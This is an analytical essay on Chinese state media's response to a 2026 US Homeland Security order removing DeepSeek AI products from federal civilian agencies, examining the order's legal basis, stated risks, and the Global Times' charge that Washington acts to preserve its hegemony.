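# Chinese state media on the US DeepSeek ban: the charge that Washington is preserving its hegemony

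## What did the United States ban, and who was answering?

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order barring products of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, from federal civilian agencies' computer systems. China's foreign ministry objected the next day. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, presented the order as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Officials in Beijing always use the Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, as a reproach, to mean a great power's domination of other countries. Commentary also contrasted the order with a call that Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, made in Shanghai for the two countries to cooperate on the risks of AI.

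The order applies to federal agencies and covers other companies' products as well as DeepSeek's. It does not affect most Americans. Headlines shortened it to a ban on DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is a privately owned company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its research. It became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American systems of the time at a much lower reported cost, and shares in American chip makers fell sharply within days. DeepSeek's models are now widely available in the United States and mostly free to use, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

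People can use DeepSeek's models in two ways, and much of the argument about the order depends on the difference between them. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fairly short program that runs them. DeepSeek publishes the weights, which makes its models open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can download the file and use the model on a machine disconnected from the internet, so nothing the user types goes back to the developer. DeepSeek also offers a hosted service through its website and phone app. In that case the model runs on the company's own servers, and every question (a "prompt") travels to them over the internet, along with any document the user attaches.

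An official who pastes a draft memo into DeepSeek's app sends the memo to China. If the agency runs the model on its own server, the memo stays there. American cloud companies also commonly host DeepSeek's weights, and an official who uses one of those services sends the memo to that company.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers, which passes on some of the strong model's ability for far less than it cost to create. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is about doing it with a competitor's. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the part of DHS that protects civilian government networks) accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting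 "billions of tokens" (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that the White House's technology adviser has called the practice "malicious exploitation". Beijing rejects the accusation.

The DeepSeek order does not cite that advisory, and could not have done, since DHS had issued the order more than six weeks earlier.

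### The law behind the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Act to 2017, when DHS told executive agencies to stop using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then created a standing procedure for such decisions.

The procedure centres on the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee drawn from several agencies. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to it. The council reviews public and non-public evidence and can recommend two measures. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product, and a removal order makes them take out what they already have. The council sends its recommendation to three officials, who decide for their own parts of the executive branch: the Secretary of Homeland Security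 for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The council set out its procedure for recommending orders in a rule that took effect in September 2021 (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). A company subject to an order has only limited recourse under the council's rules, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

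Not every use of the Act has concerned China. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup software. A federal appeals court has since backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain, relying on a broad reading of the Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

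### What agencies must do, and by when

The fullest account of the order is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site and the article has no named author, but its quotations from the notice match those in the trade press where the two overlap.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which has a release date of 24 July 2026. A copy went to Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office. The department disclosed the order only in October, when a notice signed by its general counsel, James H. Percival II, appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Sources differ by a day on the disclosure date because the notice became available on 19 October and was in the 20 October issue.

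Mullin's order was disclosed 87 days after he issued it. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, wrote that the decision came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. That is true of the disclosure, but Mullin made the decision well before the release and so cannot have been responding to it, whether or not the release affected the timing of the disclosure. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, had the sequence right.

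Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, which includes removing them from approved-product lists, service providers' equipment lists and the online marketplaces where agencies shop. They must also remove any of the companies' products they already use. Both requirements took effect when DHS issued the order.

An agency that wants to keep a product can ask CISA for an exception within 60 days. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission or the national interest, and describe any other safeguards it would use. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't make clear how the 60 days are counted. If they started on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public heard of the order. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log and control possible data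 leaks, and flag unusual activity.

### How far the order reaches

The civilian agencies, 102 according to press reports, include the Treasury, the State Department and the Justice Department. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order also applies to the agencies' prime contractors and subcontractors.

The broadest phrase in the order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", meaning other companies' software or services built with DeepSeek's technology. A clear example is an American firm's document-search tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights. An agency using that tool must remove it, even though the agency has never dealt with DeepSeek and may not know the tool contains its model. It is harder to say whether the phrase covers a product that contains no AI but whose programmers used DeepSeek to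 write some of the code, or a model that a company distilled from DeepSeek's answers. Woollacott takes the order to cover any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which would include both.

Agencies have to find DeepSeek before they can remove it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. Contractors faced a similar problem after the earlier Acronis order. National Law Review advised them to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they sold or used the company's products, but noted that the procurement rules did not make clear what counted as prohibited "use". DeepSeek can be harder to find because its open weights can be built into a product with a different name, while contractors could at least search for Acronis software by name.

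Congress already had a narrower model in a Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and any successor developed or provided by High-Flyer or a company it owns. Because that definition depends on ownership, it would seem to exclude an American product running on downloaded DeepSeek weights, which the DHS order clearly covers.

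The order does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen notes. A business with no federal contracts can still use DeepSeek's models, as can a university or a federal employee at home on a personal phone. Within the government, the order exempts national security systems and systems that hold specially compartmented intelligence. The defence and intelligence chiefs can issue their own orders for those systems under the 2018 Act, and a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

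### The reasons DHS gives

DHS says in the notice that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the risks it lists concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services broad authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and the company may also "digitally fingerprint" them by recognising a device from its particular combination of settings. Prompts from government staff or vendors may contain sensitive material. Combined, perhaps with public information, these data could yield useful intelligence on Americans or government programmes.

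The remaining risks concern software. DHS warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws, and it cites outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. (How well the evidence supports these concerns is a question for later.)

The listed risks depend on how an agency uses the model. All the data risks require text or account details to reach DeepSeek's servers, and DHS itself links its point about personal information to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". The flaws in the iPhone app affect only people who use the app. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own isolated machine faces only the possibility of malware or flaws in the model, but it has the same duty to remove DeepSeek.

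The administrative argument for such a broad ban is that a rule against a supplier is easier to enforce than a rule against certain configurations of its product, which would require inspectors to establish where each tool sends its data. But DHS already asks agencies seeking an exception to describe other safeguards, so it evidently thinks some configurations could be tolerable. Under the order, the agency has to show that a configuration is tolerable.

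DHS writes mostly about what "may" or "could" happen. The risks that Bot Mutiny reports include no case of American government data reaching Chinese authorities through DeepSeek. DHS may still know of one, because the council may rely on non-public evidence and the notice refers to evidence that came with the recommendation. A signed order is very good evidence of what agencies must do and of the reasons the department will defend in public, but it is weaker evidence of all the reasons officials had for wanting it.

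### What the Global Times is

The same caution applies to the *Global Times* (*Huanqiu Shibao*), a daily published under *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. It began in 1993 as a weekly on foreign affairs and grew into a mass-market paper with a blunt, nationalist tone. *People's Daily* can count on subscriptions from party and government offices, but the *Global Times* has to win readers and advertisers, which gives it a commercial reason to be sharp while staying loyal to the party. In 2020 the US State Department designated it a foreign mission, judging that the Chinese state controls it.

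The English edition dates from 2009 and is written for foreign readers. Some of its articles have no Chinese counterpart, and where both versions exist the wording can differ. An English article is therefore evidence of what the paper wants foreigners to hear. Finding out what it tells its much larger audience at home requires checking the Chinese articles.

China specialists have long had trouble judging how much such a paper reveals about policy. Michael Swaine, an American scholar who followed Chinese statements for the journal *China Leadership Monitor*, graded them by authority. He put statements by leaders and ministries at the top, together with the formal editorials of *People's Daily*. Commentaries under certain collective pen names, such as Zhong Sheng, which *People's Daily* uses for foreign affairs, rank below them. Most other press articles are non-authoritative, and that normally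 includes those in the *Global Times*, even though *People's Daily* owns it. Hu Xijin, who edited the *Global Times* until 2021, liked to suggest that he printed what officials thought but could not say. That may often have been true, but an editor has good reason to claim it, and readers cannot tell which articles it applies to.

An unsigned editorial (*sheping*) gives the view of the paper as an institution. On a sensitive subject, the party's propaganda authorities probably accept the line it takes, and sometimes they want that line spread. But an editorial does not bind any ministry, so a threat of retaliation in one does not mean the government has decided to retaliate.

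A signed opinion piece gives the view of its author, who may be a Chinese academic, a retired official or a foreigner. Publication shows that the editors found the argument acceptable and useful. Several such pieces making the same point in one week would suggest a campaign, but a single piece is very weak evidence of one.

News reports that quote experts are the easiest to misread. The reporter chooses whom to call and what to put in the headline, so a report can have as definite a frame (a way of telling an event that selects its cause, culprit and remedy) as any editorial, even though each judgement is formally attributed to someone else. The experts usually come from Chinese universities and research institutes, many of them state-run, and have no authority to announce policy. If the report quotes a ministry spokesperson, the quoted words state the government's position but the rest of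 the report does not, and the ministry's own transcript is a better source for them.

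## What did the Global Times argue?

The *Global Times* published an unsigned editorial and a news report about the DeepSeek order on the evening of 20 October 2026, less than two hours apart. Both present national security as a pretext. Neither contains the word "hegemony" or mentions Robert Rubin, so "preserving hegemony" describes the paper's argument rather than quoting its coverage of the order that evening. The paper had used almost exactly those words in September about a different subject.

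The editorial carries more weight because it is the paper's institutional view. Its English title, *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), evokes a traffic officer writing tickets for a car that is already out of reach. The Chinese version, *华盛顿徒劳地望着DeepSeek尾灯开罚单* (2026), has the same title and makes the same points in the same order. The news portal ifeng carried the Chinese text at 23:01 that night. People's Daily Online reprinted the English text the next morning, which suggests that the parent paper was comfortable with the line.

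### The editorial, step by step

The Global Times begins with DeepSeek's ranking on Code Arena: WebDev, a public leaderboard for models that write web applications. Two days before DHS disclosed the order, DeepSeek's new model, V4.1-Flash-1017, came top among open-source models. Its score of 1,670 also beat two closed American models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7. The paper calls this ironic. It is ironic only if DHS wanted to hold DeepSeek back, since a model's skill at web programming doesn't affect where government data goes.

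The editorial then argues that every charge in the notice relies on words like "may" and "might", without any proof. This description of the notice is mostly fair, but one of the two examples in the English version is wrong. The paper says DHS alleged that the model "could pose" multiple threat vectors, but DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to the Associated Press. The Chinese version's examples, that data may go to China and that the model may contain malware, are better because DHS did hedge both claims. The English version omits the malware claim, and neither version mentions the outside research DHS cited on critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is the least speculative item on the department's list.

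The Chinese wording is also harsher here. Where the English text has charges "on flimsy grounds", the Chinese has *mo xu you*, roughly "perhaps there is". According to tradition, the chancellor Qin Hui used the phrase to justify the case against Yue Fei, a twelfth-century general whom the court executed and Chinese people remember as a wronged patriot. The phrase now means a trumped-up charge, and it fits the paper's complaint about "may".

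Next come the precedents. Huawei built a competitive 5G network, and Washington called it a security threat. TikTok won a huge American audience, and Washington called it a surveillance tool. DeepSeek trained R1 for about $6 million and matched OpenAI models that had cost far more, and accusations of distillation followed. (The English text puts OpenAI's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese phrase means only upwards of a hundred million.)

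In each case Chinese success comes before American suspicion, and the Global Times implies that one caused the other. That may be true, but events would follow the same order if officials cared only about security, because a product that hardly any Americans use cannot collect much data from them. The list also omits the order against the Swiss company Acronis, which does not fit a pattern of punishing Chinese success.

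The paper also claims that none of the risks in the notice has ever come to light at DeepSeek, while American products have repeatedly been found to contain backdoors or leak data. Even if all of this were true, the point about American products would be a charge of hypocrisy, which would give agencies a reason to inspect those products too but no particular reason to keep DeepSeek's.

Unlike some of the first press reports, the editorial takes into account that the order was dated 24 July. It argues that in the nearly three months since then, DeepSeek improved at reasoning, coding, agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps) and cost control, and that it narrowed the gap with the best American models and soon passed them. The paper concludes that the order did nothing to slow Chinese AI and exposed Washington's "anxiety and powerlessness".

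This test is odd because the public did not know about the order for almost all of those three months, and the order applied only to civilian agencies and their contractors. Nobody could have expected it to slow research in Hangzhou. The order failed only if it was meant to slow DeepSeek down, which the paper needs to show.

The editorial then describes a broader contest between "closed-off containment" and "open-source breakout". DeepSeek publishes its weights, tools and technical documents, so people worldwide can test them. The big American companies keep their models secret, and the paper calls these black boxes the largest source of security risk. It therefore considers it contradictory to ban the open product on security grounds.

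Here the Global Times does address security on the merits, and it has a point about downloaded weights, because outsiders can run and test the model themselves. But they can't read it line by line like an ordinary program, so testing can miss problems. Openness also does nothing to protect the prompts of people who use DeepSeek's own app, and the editorial does not distinguish using the app from running the weights.

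The Global Times then says outright that "what truly worries Washington" is the speed at which China is catching up. It cites no official, document or leak to support this.

The Global Times points out that the order covers third-party products and that a bill in Congress would stop American companies from selling software built on Chinese models to the government. The American software companies Snowflake and Vercel have already put DeepSeek's technology into their products. The paper says that keeping it out amounts to locking the toolboxes of America's own developers. That overstates the order's reach, because private developers can still use what they like unless they are working on something for the government.

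In the same passage, the paper cites an unnamed AI adviser to the Trump administration, but the English and Chinese versions attribute different statements to the adviser. In English, the adviser says that AI companies should not seek administrative protection from competition, which is a criticism of companies. In Chinese, the adviser concedes that one should not readily use administrative means to block competitors, which sounds like a criticism of the government and supports the editorial's argument much better.

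The last two steps of the argument concern the future. The *Global Times* says that Chinese companies are used to working under pressure, and that DeepSeek responds to being shut out by becoming more open. It predicts that cheap, capable models will draw developers in more and more countries to the open side, until Washington's isolationism leaves it isolated. The editorial ends more mildly, saying that China and the United States each have strengths in AI and should manage the risks together. It adds that their leaders have already set up a dialogue on the subject, and that Washington damages trust by talking about cooperation while imposing bans. The paper hopes Washington will honour what the two leaders agreed. With Trump and Xi due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, the *Global Times* had good reason to finish with an appeal, and it made no threat of retaliation.

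### What the claim about motive needs

Most of these steps have nothing to do with why DHS acted. The part that does can be written as four premises:

1. DHS has shown no evidence that DeepSeek has done any harm.
2. Washington made similar charges against Huawei and TikTok after they became successful.
3. Chinese AI is quickly catching up with American AI.
4. A government that acts against a successful foreign rival without showing evidence of harm is acting out of fear of that rival.

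If all four hold, fear of China's rise explains the order. The paper states the first three but not the fourth. Its other claims are that the order failed to slow DeepSeek, that openness will win, that American developers will suffer and that the ban conflicts with the leaders' dialogue. Each of these could be true or false whether officials issued the order purely for security or out of fear.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is not believable as a general rule. Governments often act on a risk before anyone has come to harm, and Congress wrote the 2018 Act to allow this. The first premise is also about what DHS has made public, while a motive depends on what officials knew and believed, including any secret evidence. To make the case, a critic needs to identify some feature of the order that fear of competition explains and security does not.

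Three days later, another Chinese newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, published *安全借口难掩美打压中国AI企业的真实意图* (2026) (roughly, "A security pretext cannot hide America's real intention to suppress Chinese AI companies"). The commentary concentrates on the clause about third-party products. It argues that DHS went far beyond any security need when it shut out American software built with DeepSeek's models, and used access to the government market to put pressure on American companies. It cites Huawei, ZTE and the Russian firm Kaspersky as cases in which limits on government purchasing were followed by much wider restrictions. In the commentary's view, American companies that remember those cases will worry about what comes next and cut back on Chinese AI in advance.

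This is a better argument than anything in the editorial. The commentary also points out, as the *Global Times* did not, that an organisation can run DeepSeek's open models on its internal network without sending anything outside. The data risks in the notice cannot explain a ban on models run this way, though a fear of hidden flaws or the wish for an easily enforced rule might. The commentary calls the malware charge nonsense, arguing that many developers have downloaded and tested the models, but it has no comparable answer to the point about enforcement.

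*Science and Technology Daily* also hedges its claim about motive, writing that scaring American companies away from Chinese suppliers is "perhaps" one of Washington's deeper aims. The *Global Times* mocked DHS for using that kind of word, but it is appropriate here because the commentary infers the aim from the order's likely effects.

In a statement carried in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made the claim about motive without hedging, accusing Washington of using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment". MOFCOM also promised to take "all necessary measures" if the United States substantively harmed China's interests. That promise commits the ministry to little, because it did not say what would count as harm or whether the order had already caused it.

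### The news report: three approaches and a boomerang

The day's news report, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), presents the order as part of a larger American plan. It begins with the two ministries' objections and then leaves the interpretation to analysts.

Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that the United States is developing three coordinated approaches to Chinese open-source models: strengthening its measures against distillation, building open-source models of its own, and making Chinese models steadily more expensive and politically risky for American companies. The third approach works through government procurement bans, restrictions on defence supply chains and investigations in Congress, and the DeepSeek order is part of it.

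Ma's account could be right even if no one in Washington is panicking, as long as the government wants American companies to use fewer Chinese models and sees that purchasing rules can influence them. But the three kinds of activity could be uncoordinated, and the only evidence Zhang reports of a common plan is Ma's opinion. Ma's second approach also undermines the editorial published two hours earlier, because if the United States is developing open-source models to compete with China's, the contest is not simply between American closure and Chinese openness.

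Washington can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, but Ma expects the order to have a limited effect on their worldwide spread because people can download them and run them independently. Ma also expects agencies and contractors to pay substantially more for AI.

Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, says earlier American restrictions on Chinese apps and hardware failed to stop the technology spreading and hurt American innovation and competitiveness instead. As an example, the report cites Intel's request that week for an exception to a Federal Communications Commission ban on foreign-made advanced robotics. Intel told the commission it needed certain machines to make chips, no proven domestic alternatives met its requirements, and replacing the machines would take years.

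Intel's petition is good evidence that a broad ban can hurt the country that imposes it, but a poor guide to the DeepSeek order. Intel had nothing to switch to, whereas the analysts in the same report expect agencies to move to more expensive AI tools. A government may knowingly spend more in exchange for security. The backfire argument is therefore about whether the order is worth the extra expense, and it doesn't help establish the motive.

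Zhang ends with figures from the American broadcaster CNBC on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Every week since 8 February 2026, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 per cent of the tokens American companies used there, reaching as much as 46 per cent. The figures cover one platform, but they support Ma's point that demand for Chinese models outside government is large. They also help explain why a government worried about dependence, for whatever reason, would start with its own purchases.

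### Where the words "preserving hegemony" come from

No late-October *Global Times* commentary that accuses Washington of using the DeepSeek order to preserve its hegemony, and cites Rubin against it, has come to light in the English edition, the Chinese edition or reprints, though one may exist. The closest wording is in a *Global Times* report that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished on 24 September as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). That report is not about the order, which Mullin had already signed but which did not become public until almost four weeks later.

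The Global Times wrote about an American argument over whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had replied that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Chinese experts, including Ma Jihua, told the paper that the two positions had the same underlying logic, "containing China's AI development and preserving US technological hegemony". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, added that American politicians and technology companies all regard AI as the key to whether US global hegemony can continue.

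In the English text, the word "hegemony" appears only in the reporter's paraphrases of the experts, not in their quoted remarks, so it is hard to tell whether Ma and Li chose it or the paper did. When Ma commented on the DeepSeek order itself a month later, the word did not appear.

A more serious weakness of the September argument is that it takes both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as evidence of a wish to preserve hegemony. It is difficult to think of an American policy on AI that could not be read the same way, so the argument does little to explain either choice. The charge has some support in this case, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and Johnson had mentioned China explicitly. But the supposed common logic adds nothing to those statements.

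The contrast between a ban and cooperation developed separately. In mid-September, Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, contrasted American "anxiety" with the need to work together on risks that even the winner of the AI race could not escape. The October editorial contrasted the order with the agreement between Trump and Xi. On 5 November, Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, opened with a call for "constructive cooperation" from Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative of the International Telecommunication Union, then turned immediately to the order.

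Eastmoney's *美国前财政部长鲁宾：中美应高度重视AI安全并加强合作* (2026), a report from the state news service Xinhua Finance, covers Rubin's remarks at the Bund Summit, an annual finance and policy conference in Shanghai, on the day DHS disclosed the order. It doesn't mention DeepSeek. The editorial could naturally have cited Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary who had just asked for cooperation, but it relied on the two presidents instead.

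### Powerless and dominant at once

The editorial describes the US government as a hegemon, able to impose its will on others, but also as unable to slow down one company. If both descriptions belong to the same argument, they need some reconciling.

The *Global Times* told foreign and Chinese readers the same story. Both versions of its October editorial use the phrase "anxiety and powerlessness", and neither uses "hegemony". The editorial does differ from the paper's September report, including on the facts. In September the *Global Times* quoted JPMorgan's judgement that the United States "still leads in capability", along with a Stanford estimate that only 2.7 per cent separated the two countries' best models. In October it described DeepSeek as already ahead.

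The editorial contradicts itself. In one paragraph, it claims that DeepSeek has overtaken the best American models and left Washington far behind. A few paragraphs later, it says Washington's real worry is how fast China is "catching up".

The best reconciliation comes from an article published on 13 August in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Haiwainet's *在AI领域筑墙设垒，美国困住的是谁* (2026), roughly "By building walls in AI, whom is America trapping?" In it, Zhang Monan, a researcher at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, said that the United States wants to use AI to prolong its hegemony and is also intensely anxious about China's rise. According to Zhang, Washington had hoped to keep Chinese foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, 24 months behind its own. Assessments now put the gap at about eight months. As the lead shrinks,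 Washington adds restrictions, Chinese companies respond by developing their own technology faster, and Washington becomes more anxious.

On this reading, the United States can be both dominant and weak. It still holds the stronger position and has powerful tools, including control over access to the American market, but using them no longer gets it what it wants. Fear connects its dominance and its weakness, because only a country with a lead can be afraid of losing it. The charge that Washington is trying to preserve its hegemony is therefore consistent with the claim that it is weak, since it may try and fail.

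To adopt this reading, the *Global Times* would have to give up its joke about Washington staring at its rival's taillights, because a country eight months ahead has its rival behind it. If DeepSeek has passed the best American models, Washington might be trying to recover a lead or to protect its companies from a better product, but it would have no lead in this field to preserve. The paper could define hegemony more broadly, to include chips, cloud computing and finance as well as models. The charge would then be consistent with DeepSeek's success, but the ranking that opens the editorial would no longer show that Washington had lost.

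## Where does the charge of hegemony come from, and who else made it?

Chinese scholars and state outlets had been calling American AI policy hegemonic for months when Mullin issued the DeepSeek order, and the *Global Times* had done so three days earlier. Neither of the two Chinese ministries that responded to the order called it hegemonic, and the newspapers mostly did not use the word either.

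### An old word for rule by force

In the seventh century BC, the *ba* in *baquan* meant a lord who led the other Chinese states through military strength while the king kept his title. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, later defined a *ba* as a ruler who uses force while pretending to be benevolent. Modern accusations of hegemony usually also pair domination with a false pretext.

In the 1960s and 1970s Chinese officials accused both superpowers of "hegemonism", and increasingly aimed the charge at the Soviet Union. The United States also used the term in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the American and Chinese governments declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed anyone else's attempts to do so, with Moscow in mind. China's 1982 constitution commits the country to opposing imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism, and its leaders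 regularly promise that China will never seek hegemony.

*US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a report China's Foreign Ministry published in February 2023, is the fullest official version of the charge. It came out about two weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The report divides American hegemony into political, military, economic, technological and cultural kinds. Its section on technology describes American pressure on Japan's chip makers in the 1980s and later on Huawei and TikTok, the two companies that the *Global Times* would cite as precedents in its editorial on DeepSeek.

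The ministry also wrote in a 2023 report that Washington had overstretched the concept of national security to suppress Huawei. It described overstretching as one way the United States maintains its technological hegemony. When a spokesperson complains of overstretching today, readers who know the report can infer the charge of hegemony, although the spokesperson hasn't made it.

Marxist scholars in China were meanwhile developing a theory of digital hegemony. Hu argued in 2024 that American digital hegemony is the newest form of imperialism, in *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判* (roughly, "A critique of US digital hegemony from the perspective of digital imperialism"). Hu defines hegemony as a great power's ability to largely impose its economic, political, cultural, military and diplomatic will on the system of states. In 2025, Chen extended the argument to AI in *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对* (roughly, "Why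 digital colonialism arises in the age of AI, and China's response"), describing a Western system of control over other countries' platforms, data and ideology.

### From digital hegemony to AI hegemony

Newspaper writers made the charge before the theory appeared. In February 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, Ding, a senior editor at *People's Daily*, published *What US should grasp from DeepSeek's technological leap* in the *Global Times*. The column compared Washington to a Go player trying to hem in an opponent who already controls the board, and blamed the mistake on "hegemonism's arrogance".

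The language of hegemony returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. The American news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to ban such models. On 21 July, Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, quoted Chinese experts who attributed the push to American fears for the country's "global technological hegemony". The next day, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quoted Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Washington could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were stealing from American companies. Zhou said the remarks showed anxiety about China's rise and "continued adherence to a technological hegemony mindset".

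Zhou's comment is better evidence than the September report that Sputnik republished, because Zhou is quoted using the word. Zhou also works at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, which belongs to MOFCOM. The comment shows that a researcher so close to the ministry could use the word in public, though Zhou's job doesn't make the comment ministry policy.

These two reports came out three days and two days before the date on the DeepSeek order, so the *Global Times* already had its explanation of American restrictions before Mullin issued this one. That explanation could still be right about the DeepSeek order, but nobody needed to read the DHS notice to make the charge in October.

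In August, an editorial in *China Daily*, the main English-language state newspaper, made much the same point about motive as Zhou but used a more neutral word than *baquan*. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had made people realise that American "dominance" in AI was no longer assured, and that blaming China was politically easier than facing a strong competitor. "Dominance" describes a market position that a company or country might have earned, without the condemnation that *baquan* carries.

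The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on digital hegemony by Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* gives an English translation. Cai describes a system whose parts strengthen one another. American chips and software provide the technical base, and platforms such as Google's and Amazon's spread it to other countries. The platforms collect data that improve the technology, and American rules and standards make the system hard to leave. She writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

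In her account of the Huawei case, Cai uses *mo xu you*, a phrase for a trumped-up charge. The *Global Times* later applied the same phrase to the case against DeepSeek. Cai also lists supply-chain compliance among the ways Washington decides which companies may do business. The DeepSeek order is based on a supply-chain law, which fits that description.

The order is also an awkward example for Cai because she argues that every country has the right to manage its own digital infrastructure and data. A government that decides what software may run on its own computers is exercising that right. Her theory better fits US pressure on the Netherlands to restrict exports of chip-making machines, which she also mentions, because there the United States is imposing its will on another state. It applies to the DeepSeek order only through the order's effects on companies outside the government.

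The newsletter that translated Cai raises a different objection, that she treats the interests of American companies and the American state as identical, although Anthropic and Nvidia have both clashed with Washington. It adds that her first audience is the party's own officials and policy advisers. In the newsletter's view, the article helps justify China's spending on replacing American technology, and its publication after the Trump–Xi summit in May shows that better relations had not changed Beijing's long-term plans.

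### The article of 10 October

Nine days before DHS disclosed the order, the financial portal Eastmoney carried *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026), roughly "The substance of US AI hegemony and digital colonialism, and the harm they do to the world". The only body credited under the headline is China News Service, a state agency that writes mainly for Chinese people overseas and in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The article refers to "our country's" position and lists numbered charges and remedies, as an official position paper would, but this is not enough evidence to attribute it to a ministry or think tank.

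The article opens by accusing the United States of using AI as a strategic tool to maintain its global hegemony. Of the Chinese-language texts discussed here, it comes closest to the charge of "preserving hegemony". Five accusations follow, all built in the same way, with an American slogan and the practice it supposedly hides:

- "free flow of data" hides the plunder of other countries' data
- "national security" hides technological nationalism
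- "open innovation" hides a readiness to cut off supply
- "rules-based order" hides rules that bind only others
- "trustworthy AI" hides ideological manipulation

Most of the article's examples are of Washington withholding things, such as advanced chips and the weights of its best models. The article also cites the Defense Department's decision to list an American AI company as a supply-chain risk, and says that Washington has stretched the idea of security without limit.

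In the DeepSeek order, Washington does the opposite and refuses something that China offers. The article's theory can explain that too, but only because "national security" can serve as a pretext both for selling too little and for buying too little. A reader who accepted the article on 10 October would already have had an explanation for the order on the 19th, whatever reasons DHS gave.

### What the two ministries said

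Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, was the first to respond, at the regular briefing on the afternoon of 20 October. An Agence France-Presse reporter asked about the order and the concern behind it that sensitive data might leave the country. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), Mao said that China "consistently opposes overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising science, technology and trade, and that it would resolutely protect the rights of Chinese companies.

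The word "consistently" (*yiguan* in the Chinese text that ifeng carried) shows that the reply was a standing position. Mao did not dispute any of the risks in the notice, ask for the order to be withdrawn or mention cooperation. The word "slams" in Xinhua's headline suggests more anger than anything she said.

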